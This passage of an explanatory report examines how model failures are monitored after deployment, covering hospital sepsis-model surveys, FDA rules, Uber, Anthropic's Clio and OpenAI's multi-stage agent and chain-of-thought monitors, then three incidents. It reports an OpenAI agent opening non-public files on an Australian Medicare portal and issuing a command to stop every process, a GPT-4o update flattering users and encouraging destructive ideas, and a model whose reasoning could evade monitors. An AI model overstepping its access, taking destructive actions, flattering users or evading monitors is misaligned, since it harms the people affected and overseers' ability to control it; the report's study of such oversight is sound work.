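The 2024 monitoring figure also depends on which hospitals count as users. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.1%, close to the federal figure. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports 53.3%. The second study included hospitals whose models aren't connected to patient records, which may explain the lower result.

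All these monitoring figures probably overstate how many hospitals watch their models continuously. The question was about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked each model once, a month after launch, could truthfully answer "all". As in the surveys of other industries, no question covered alert thresholds. About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 didn't respond, and the researchers could adjust for hospitals' size and ownership but not for their interest in the subject.

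In 2024, 18% of hospitals answered "don't know" to the question about monitoring. The respondent was typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital probably has no reliable way to alert its leaders to a failing model.

When asked who was accountable for evaluating models, 74% of the hospitals named more than one group. The most common answer was a committee for predictive models, at 66%, followed by department heads, at 60%. The answers don't show who would receive an alarm at night or whether that person could switch a model off.

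### Why some hospitals check less

Chang and colleagues found that 62% of hospitals belonging to a larger group evaluated or monitored most of their models after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. Over one year, the share of group hospitals testing most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals doing so fell from 44% to 41%.

A hospital group can pay for one data science team and share it among all its hospitals. This may also help explain why 81% of for-profit hospitals reported monitoring most of their models, against 56% of non-profits. The sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals, and if many of them belong to a few chains, decisions at a few head offices could account for the difference.

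Nong and her colleagues also found more local testing at hospitals with high profit margins and at those that had developed their own models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists their suggested reasons why other hospitals don't test. Testing costs money, takes technical skill and brings no financial reward, and some hospitals may underestimate the possible harm or think that nobody requires testing.

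Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure detection rates precisely, a problem that money can't solve. Dutta and colleagues included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote. In five and a half months, the two had 102 sepsis cases between them under the research definition and 19 under Medicare's. With about 50 cases, one hospital could estimate a detection rate of 60% only to within about 14 percentage points either way.

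### What the FDA requires after approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before companies can sell them, and had authorised over 1,451 by the end of 2025, according to Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. But much of the AI in health care, including some hospital models, falls outside conventional regulation, and the hospital's own checks may be the only ones those models get.

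Once a device is approved, its manufacturer has to report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused or contributed to. This works reasonably well for a pump that stops but less well for a sepsis model, because a doctor who gets no alert may blame a delayed diagnosis on the disease or a busy night rather than the model. The FDA can order follow-up studies of particular devices, but it doesn't routinely require manufacturers to measure accuracy at each hospital.

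Manufacturers also normally need a new review before they make a significant change to a device. For AI, the FDA lets them agree some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. For example, a company could plan to retrain its model every year and release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one without more false alarms. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make these changes without applying again.

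Such a plan covers changes to the model, but it doesn't by itself detect a decline caused by changes in the patients. Few manufacturers seem to plan for that. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This is compatible with the 58% of hospitals that report monitoring, because the 9% is a share of products, not hospitals.

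In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a response when performance falls. The request does not require anyone to monitor these devices.

The results from the four health systems suggest that approval of a model can't replace local testing. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis that found the FDA had authorised most AI devices from past data at a single site. If a company had tested the revised sepsis model only at MetroHealth, it would have reported an AUROC of 0.92 and about 50 alerts per 1,000 visits in its application. A hospital like Michigan that relied on those figures would have needed nearly four times as many alerts to catch the same share of cases.

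Local training makes approval harder still. All four systems had trained the revised model on their own patients, so each used a slightly different model. The study therefore can't show how well the version Epic supplies would work without local training. A regulator could approve the training procedure and require each hospital to test its trained model before switching on the alerts.

Small hospitals would need help to meet such a requirement. Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data and that vendors supply ready-made testing tools. They also question whether hospitals that can't afford to evaluate AI should use it at all. A ban would protect patients from bad models but could deprive them of useful ones. At Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, the revised model had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as for the whole group, although these hospitals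 could draw on the group's data and specialists.

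## How companies describe their own monitoring

Outside researchers used hospital records to test Epic's sepsis model. Most companies don't give outsiders that kind of access, so the public has to rely on what the companies choose to publish. Uber, Anthropic and OpenAI have described their monitoring in some detail.

### How Uber releases a new model

Uber's internal platform, Michelangelo, runs models for over 400 uses and makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak times. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the safeguards the company added in the first half of 2025.

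Uber's checks start with the data. If a driver's phone sends no speed reading and the software records a zero, a model may mistake a moving car for a parked one. Uber requires engineers to mark missing values as missing, and to fill any gaps the same way in training and in live use. The platform also checks for wrong data types and unusual distributions. During training it records what each input normally looks like, so that engineers can later compare live data with that record.

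Before release, engineers run the new version on past data, which Uber calls backtesting. Many models also go through shadow testing, a silent trial like Mass General Brigham's, in which the new version runs beside the old one on live inputs. A version that passes then handles a small share of real traffic. If its error rate, response time or processor use crosses a threshold, the platform automatically goes back to the last good version.

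After release, a tool called Hue tracks response times, drift in the inputs, the spread of the model's scores and its calibration (whether, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time). Hue can alert engineers, and in high-risk cases the platform can also block a new version until they fix the problem.

### Which steps protect people

Most of these steps protect the quality of the service, but some of Uber's models also affect physical safety. An older Uber page describes Ride Check, which uses GPS and other sensors in the driver's phone to detect possible crashes.

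Suppose a similar crash detector monitors a million trips a day, 10 of which end in a crash. It flags 200 trips, including 9 of the crashes. Engineers then release a new version that detects only 5 of the 10 crashes.

| Step | Would it reveal the missed crashes? | What it mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data checks | Only if faulty data caused them | Quality of predictions |
| Backtesting | Yes, if the records show which trips ended in crashes | People, if engineers count dangerous errors |
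| Shadow testing | Yes, if somebody compares both versions on confirmed crashes | People, if engineers count dangerous errors |
| Gradual release with automatic return | Probably not, because the new version runs as smoothly as the old one | Continuity of service |
| Live monitoring | Only if it includes what happened on the trips | Quality and continuity of service |

The "error rate" that triggers an automatic return presumably means failed requests, since Uber lists it beside response time and processor use. Gradual release is also weak at catching rare dangerous events. At 10 crashes a day, a new version handling 1% of trips would encounter one crash every ten days, and Uber would probably have released it fully before anybody noticed a pattern. Shadow testing can cover all 10 crashes each day.

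But Uber's fully automatic form of shadow testing mainly looks for drift in the predictions. In the example, flagged trips would fall from 200 to 196, while chance alone moves the number by about 14 either way. To find the missed crashes, the team would need the other form of shadow testing, which allows custom measures but takes more work to set up. The software can therefore protect passengers as well as the service only if a team has specified which errors are dangerous.

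### What Uber's coverage figures mean

Uber reports that over 75% of its critical online use cases include shadow testing, and that it planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. By mid-2025, over 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level of its safety programme. Uber doesn't explain what makes a model critical or what the Intermediate level requires.

Uber's scoring system gives full credit for shadow testing to teams that run their own experiments on how a new model affects business measures, such as the share of people who make a purchase. A team could therefore earn that credit with an experiment that measured only sales.

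The safety score combines four measures of coverage: recent evaluation on past data, shadow testing, tests of the code, and monitoring with alerts. Teams get credit for having these checks, whether or not the checks catch anything. A separate score covers accuracy and drift. According to Uber's *Model Excellence Scores*, this score uses the idea of a service level agreement, a promise to keep performance at a stated level.

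Uber also says it now detects performance declines within hours, whereas they used to last for days. That would be a large improvement, but the company doesn't publish the measurements behind the claim, the share of problems its monitors miss, or how many alarms are false.

### Summaries of use at Anthropic

Uber can often check a prediction against what happened on a trip. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to score, and they may contain things users want to keep private. Anthropic says that privacy, along with the scale and variety of use, makes comprehensive safety monitoring very difficult.

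Anthropic's partial solution is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe as a tool for studying use while preserving privacy. According to Willison's blog post, also titled *Clio*, Anthropic's model Claude summarises the conversations, sorts the summaries into groups and then analyses the groups. This is meant to filter out private details long before any person sees the results. Staff might learn that many people want help with cover letters, without reading anybody's letter.

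Tamkin and colleagues report using Clio to find coordinated abuse, to watch for unexpected problems when Anthropic launches new capabilities, and to improve its other monitors. Suppose 300 accounts each ask for a slightly different five-star review of the same blender. Each conversation looks harmless, but a group of 300 would stand out. Clio can reveal this pattern without anyone having anticipated it, whereas a filter generally catches only the kinds of misuse its designers had in mind.

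Clio looks for patterns, so it is less suited to finding one person who asks one dangerous question. It also can't stop a conversation, so it can't replace a runtime monitor. Because Claude writes the summaries, a harmful request that Claude fails to recognise may look ordinary in the summary.

### Counting suspended accounts

Developers also enforce usage policies, for instance by suspending accounts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 developers disclose how they enforce these policies and publish statistics on how often they enforce them. Anthropic met all five of the index's criteria on usage policies, including those two, and OpenAI met three.

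Such statistics are a poor measure of how well detection works. A company that suspends 10,000 accounts may have caught nearly all the abusers or a tenth of them. The number of suspensions it later reverses would give a rough idea of its false alarms, but the index no longer includes questions about justifying and appealing decisions.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know the total amount of misuse. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 providers and found that providers report child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

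### OpenAI's monitoring of whole tasks

AI agents can do harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. For example, opening a customer list, compressing a file and sending an email could together amount to data theft.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. Before restoring limited access, the company added a monitor that follows the model's whole series of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who wants the task finished but must decide whether the work should continue.

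OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the actions the safeguards caught.

One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out and did nothing, so "low severity" fairly describes the damage, but it is less convincing as a description of what the model tried to do. The test also used the kind of failure that had led OpenAI to build the safeguards. Dang and colleagues' experiments with image monitors suggest that results will be worse for failures nobody has seen before.

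### Who gets the alarm at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives more detail about what the company monitored. Before that summer, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their largest runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It had not monitored every training run or every use in which a model had access to tools.

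OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a newer model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. In a later policy statement, OpenAI says that monitoring of Astra is universal and covers the model's full series of actions as well as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers.

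The August account describes monitoring in several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the history of the task. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning.

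If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Of the three companies, OpenAI comes closest to describing the full chain from the hinge factory, because it says who responds and gives them a deadline. The default is also useful, since a team that is unsure has to stop the work. But the two periods can add up to an hour, twice the delay that Carlucci and colleagues questioned. OpenAI also doesn't report how often it meets its 30-minute target.

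### The missing error rates

OpenAI's accounts don't give the rate at which the monitoring misses dangerous actions or raises false alarms. An invented example shows how much depends on these numbers. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a day, of which 5 go dangerously wrong:

- The first stage passes on 95% of the dangerous sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 505 sessions in all.
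- The second stage confirms 90% of the dangerous sessions it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones.
- Staff get about 14 urgent alarms a day, of which 4 are real.

The second stage spares staff nearly 500 false alarms a day, but it can't catch dangerous sessions the first stage missed. Together, the two stages miss about one dangerous session in seven. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless sessions it received instead of 2%, staff would get about 50 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, these would take 25 hours a day to investigate, and the company would be tempted to raise the threshold.

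Computing costs could similarly tempt a company in a hurry to monitor less, and outsiders would find it hard to notice. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

These accounts are still useful evidence. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that its earlier monitoring had gaps, so that admission is easier to believe. Its account of who must respond can be checked later against what happened in an incident. Favourable claims without figures need the most caution. For example, OpenAI said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access, but it could only have seen what its monitoring or staff noticed.

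### When the monitor depends on the model's design

OpenAI's monitoring depends heavily on the model itself, not just the system around it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing.

Fortune (2026) reported that a design that makes Astra cheaper to run also leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language, where people can't easily follow it. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for Astra that such models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but it found Astra less likely overall than Sol to break safety restrictions.

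A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may work less well after engineers change the model, so the developer has to test it again for each new design. Engineers who make a model more efficient, for example, could weaken a monitor that another team runs.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before large training runs. It had done something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while gathering evidence from smaller ones. A safety case would also require OpenAI to write down why that evidence is sufficient. If the argument relied on monitoring, reviewers could ask for the monitor's miss rate and for reasons to expect the same rate with a more capable model.

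### What outsiders can check

Epic's first sepsis model did worse in Michigan's test than in the company's own. A similar gap could exist for any of these companies' monitors, and existing outside checks would probably not reveal it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has seven criteria under "post-deployment monitoring". Wan and colleagues looked for:

- rewards for people who report flaws
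- a process for disclosing flaws responsibly
- legal protection for outside researchers acting in good faith
- reporting of security incidents
- reporting of misuse
- coordination with governments
- a way for users to give feedback

The 13 companies met 43% of these criteria on average. OpenAI met five, Anthropic four, Google three and xAI none. The 13 companies averaged only 25% on information about how people use their models, although Wan and colleagues describe Anthropic as a leader there because it published findings from a million conversations.

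A company gets these points for what it discloses. It could get full marks for seven well-written policies even if its monitor were useless, and it would score zero if it had excellent monitors but published nothing about them. The index includes a question about evidence that the safety measures developers train into a model work, but no equivalent question about monitors, so it tests model-level claims more closely than system-level ones.

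The index is also partly out of date because it scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before OpenAI's changes in 2026. The average score for all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but companies didn't necessarily become more secretive, because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and kept only 9 unchanged.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled its information themselves.

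Partnership on AI found that even the leading providers had made moderate progress at best on reporting incidents and policy violations, and that progress elsewhere was limited. It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. A regulator may learn how well a monitor works without customers and researchers finding out.

Researchers can test some monitoring methods themselves. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to evaluate the monitoring of reasoning, along with code for g-mean², the square of the g-mean that Dang and colleagues used to choose thresholds. OpenAI therefore has a measure that reflects both misses and false alarms, but a score on these datasets wouldn't show how its monitors perform in live use.

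Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company, could measure how reliable its monitoring is. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit them. The evaluators could insert harmless test sessions that imitate dangerous behaviour, without warning the staff who respond to alarms. If the monitor caught all of 100 such sessions, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Confirming a rate below 1% would require about 300 catches in a row. The evaluators could also review a random sample of alarms to measure how many were false.

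Such tests would be most convincing if the evaluators chose the sessions themselves and could publish the results without the company's approval. Under a voluntary pledge, the company can refuse either condition. OpenAI itself argued in September that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A law could require developers to give evaluators both rights.

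## What incident investigations reveal

Companies rarely have to publish how well their monitoring works, but after a failure some details can emerge through regulators' questions, requests for emails by members of parliament, or the company's own explanation. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public dates to compare. A ChatGPT update flattered users, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal.

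For each incident, it helps to ask what requirement was in force, whether any monitor measured it, who noticed the breach, how many days passed before the harm ended, and what changed afterwards. Those days consist of a detection delay, from the start of the breach until somebody responsible for the system knows about it, and a response delay, from then until somebody stops the harm. A better monitor does not shorten the response delay.

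### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the new version was overly agreeable and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour can raise mental health concerns.

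OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a sycophancy metric that a new version had to meet before release.

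The checks OpenAI did run mostly looked good. The update did well on test questions about topics including maths, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered risks from malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of the experts who try each model by hand said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

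Users' ratings were a particularly poor check on this update because OpenAI had also added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company was therefore both training and testing the model partly on whether it pleased users. If people like answers that agree with them, sycophancy would improve the model's results in both.

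An average rating can also hide failures in the conversations that matter most, as SMIRK's average hid the results for the construction worker. Even a separate rating for people in a crisis could make the system look safer than it is, because they may be glad to hear that a dangerous plan is a good one.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem within about three days of starting the rollout and removed it within five.

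This was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update dangerously encouraged only one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI's monitoring helped, because the signals staff were watching included users' own complaints.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It now planned to publish fuller release notes and offer volunteers an early trial.

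OpenAI's commitment to listen to testers still needs a threshold. Suppose 20 people test each update, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a good one. At least one of them will object to about 64% of good updates, so OpenAI could hardly block a launch over every objection. If it required three objections to block a launch, it would hold up only about 8% of good updates. OpenAI could set this threshold without defining sycophancy precisely.

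OpenAI wrote this account itself, but parts of it are unflattering, especially the admission that the company overruled its testers' doubts. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) compared the account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, although he had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin".

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its signals, and to stay stopped. Checking whether a driver has complied is much easier than checking for flattery, because the bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm.

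Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, explains why the company's driverless taxis broke the rule on waiting for school buses. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

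The older features had not caused this behaviour before the new release. OpenAI's early assessment of its update was similarly that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the combination seemed to have caused the harm. Engineers who test changes one at a time can miss such problems.

Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The recall report doesn't give the exact day, so the delay between the first known event and finding the cause was between 9 and 38 days.

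Buses in the Austin Independent School District carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, so the district had ground truth that didn't depend on Waymo's software. The district mails a notice to each vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025).

An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). A media report of an Atlanta incident on 22 September prompted NHTSA to open an investigation. The regulator had only one incident on file at that point, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and officials judged that there had very probably been others (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school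 bus*, 2025). The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents by 20 November.

| Date | Days after first known event | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 September 2025 | 0 | A Waymo car passes a bus before the stop arm has folded back |
| 17 October | 25 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | 38 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software fix |
| 5 November | 44 | The fix reaches the first cars |
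| 17 November | 56 | The fix reaches the last cars |
| 20 November | 59 | The school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school travel times |
| 2 December | 71 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | 79 | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall did not change how the cars drove, because they all already had the new software, but it put the cause and the dates on public record. NHTSA may have hastened the recall. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving at school travel times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's board decided to issue one eight days later.

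NHTSA then sent Waymo a much longer list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how Waymo had learned of each incident, how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and how the company monitors whether its cars obey bus signals. A company that fails to answer can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, which gives Waymo a stronger reason to answer fully than it has when writing for its own website.

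The district had asked Waymo to temporarily keep its cars off the road for about eight hours on school days. In effect, this would have removed school travel times from the cars' operational design domain until the fix was shown to work. Waymo declined, saying it believed the software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

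### Whether Waymo's fix worked

Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that 5 of the 19 violations it had on video came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. But the district's videos end on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the updates. The cars in those five cases may still have had the old software, so the violations are better evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early than that the updates failed.

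Violations continued after the fix. The district had recorded 24 by mid-January, including four after Waymo filed the recall report, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Before the fix, the average was about 1.5 a week. At that rate, there would have been about nine more violations between 17 November and 12 January, assuming six school weeks, but the district recorded five. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in nine chance of seeing five or fewer, so this is only weak evidence of improvement.

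The fix may have corrected the defect that Waymo described without solving the whole problem. Waymo attributed 12 citations to that defect, which leaves at least 7 of the district's first 19 violations unexplained. Blad (2026) also reports, in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations starting in May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

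The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them, found a very different cause in one case. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. An unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

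The car first stopped and asked for help, which a test of the driving software alone might have counted as a success. The person who was supposed to make the system safer then made the error. Waymo could require two workers to agree before a car moves, but if both looked at the same unclear video, they might well make the same mistake. It could also give them a clearer view, or prevent the car from moving while its sensors detect an extended stop arm.

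In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had counted came after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But the period after the fix was also much longer, so the count alone doesn't show that the fix failed. If Waymo's cars passed 10 buses a week for 8 weeks before the fix and 2.5 a week for 40 school weeks afterwards, there would be 80 incidents before and 100 after, even though the weekly rate fell by three quarters.

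Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the buses' cameras recorded as reliably as before, the lack of citations would be good evidence that later changes worked, but not that the original fix did.

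Waymo and the district also disagree about what to compare the violations with. Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and cites a figure of over 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The district replies that about 98% of the people who got a violation notice in the first semester didn't get a second. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met. Neither figure does this, but NHTSA asked Waymo for its half of the calculation.

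Texas law doesn't set an acceptable rate of illegal passes, because every one is a violation. But Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses when it decided on the recall. The district seems to have used a threshold of zero, while Waymo's public argument implies one near human performance.

### The Australian government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent opened both public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At a minimum, such an agent should be required to use only the data that the portal offers to the public.

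Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. Officials wrote most of these to get their work done, not to explain themselves to the public, which makes them unusually good evidence about who knew what and when. In Australian time, the main dates are:

- **19 June, between 4 and 5am:** the agent opens the files.
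- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
- **10 September, 2.42am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September, 2.12pm:** the agency's security staff find the email.
- **15 September, 6pm:** the agency takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** the Prime Minister's office learns of the incident.

The Australian government heard from OpenAI on 10 September, just under 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was the date in the United States. Counting from that date gives 84 days, but it was already 19 June in Australia.

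OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find out what its agent had done. It found the incident by searching through billions of evaluation and training runs, which it could do only because it had kept the records. No alarm seems to have led anyone to act at the time, which is consistent with the monitoring gaps OpenAI later admitted.

Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email, and a better monitor wouldn't have shortened that delay. OpenAI may have spent some of that time establishing what the agent had accessed. It told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

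A reporting deadline like the EU AI Act's starts when the company learns of an incident, so it would not have helped OpenAI find this one sooner.

The warning then waited almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to the agency's inbox for public tips, which is checked once a day. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, so an agreed emergency contact might have saved a day and a half. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, having rated the incident "low" in impact.

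About 88 days passed between the breach and the closure of the portal. OpenAI took about three fifths of that time to find the incident and another third to report it, while the agency took less than a tenth to respond.

The agency set up a team to fix the portal's code and considered retiring the portal. The government formed a taskforce to review the incident urgently, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. By 18 September, a minister's staffer had read that OpenAI would publish incidents within 6 business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied the 12-day limit from 12 August, it would have disclosed this incident before the end of August.

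An outsider was also the first to report an attack in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### The bias in incident reports

People investigate an incident because a problem got past the monitoring, so the cases where a monitor worked are mostly missing from the evidence. The investigated cases therefore don't show whether monitoring usually fails.

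Suppose two companies each have 100 dangerous faults a year. One company's monitors stop 95 of them before they cause harm, and the other's stop 50. An investigator who studies the 55 resulting incidents will find that in every one a monitor failed or was missing, so the files from the two companies will look alike. To tell which company monitors better, the investigator would need to know how many faults the monitors stopped, and companies seldom publish that.

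Organisations also find incidents only where someone looks for them. Austin's school buses have cameras, which recorded Waymo's violations there. A district without cameras could have had just as many violations and reported none. OpenAI found the Australian incident because it searched its old records. A regulator that penalised companies based only on the number of incidents they report would give them a reason to stop looking.

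Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross, and the company changed its operations the same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A failure such as passing a school bus is harder to notice, because the car carries on to its destination and most of its records look like those of a normal trip.

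The delays in these three cases are probably shorter than is typical for such incidents, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still undiscovered. Suppose ten breaches happen on 1 January. The company finds five after 10 days, three after 100 days and two after 400 days. A researcher who counts at the end of January sees five breaches, with an average delay of 10 days. By the end of the year, the researcher sees eight, with an average of 44 days. The average for all ten is 115 days.

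Two independent sets of records can reduce the problem. Suppose a school district's cameras record 19 violations in a city, Waymo's own monitoring finds 30, and 15 appear in both. Waymo's monitoring has caught 15 of the district's 19, or 79%. If it catches the same share of all violations, the true total is about 38, and about four violations appear in neither set. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

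The estimate is too low if both monitors tend to miss the same violations, for example those that happen in the dark. But it gives a rough miss rate for a monitor in real use, which none of the three incidents provides on its own. Waymo's answers to NHTSA's question about how the company learned of each incident could provide the necessary data, if NHTSA published them.

A single incident is more useful as evidence against a claim that some check is enough. The GPT-4o update clearly shows that a chatbot can get good user ratings while behaving badly, and the case on 12 January shows that a person in the loop can miss what the software can't catch.

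### The three incidents compared

| Question | GPT-4o update | Waymo and school buses | Australian portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What requirement was in force? | OpenAI's written principle against sycophancy | Texas law on stopping for school buses | Keep to the data that is open to the public |
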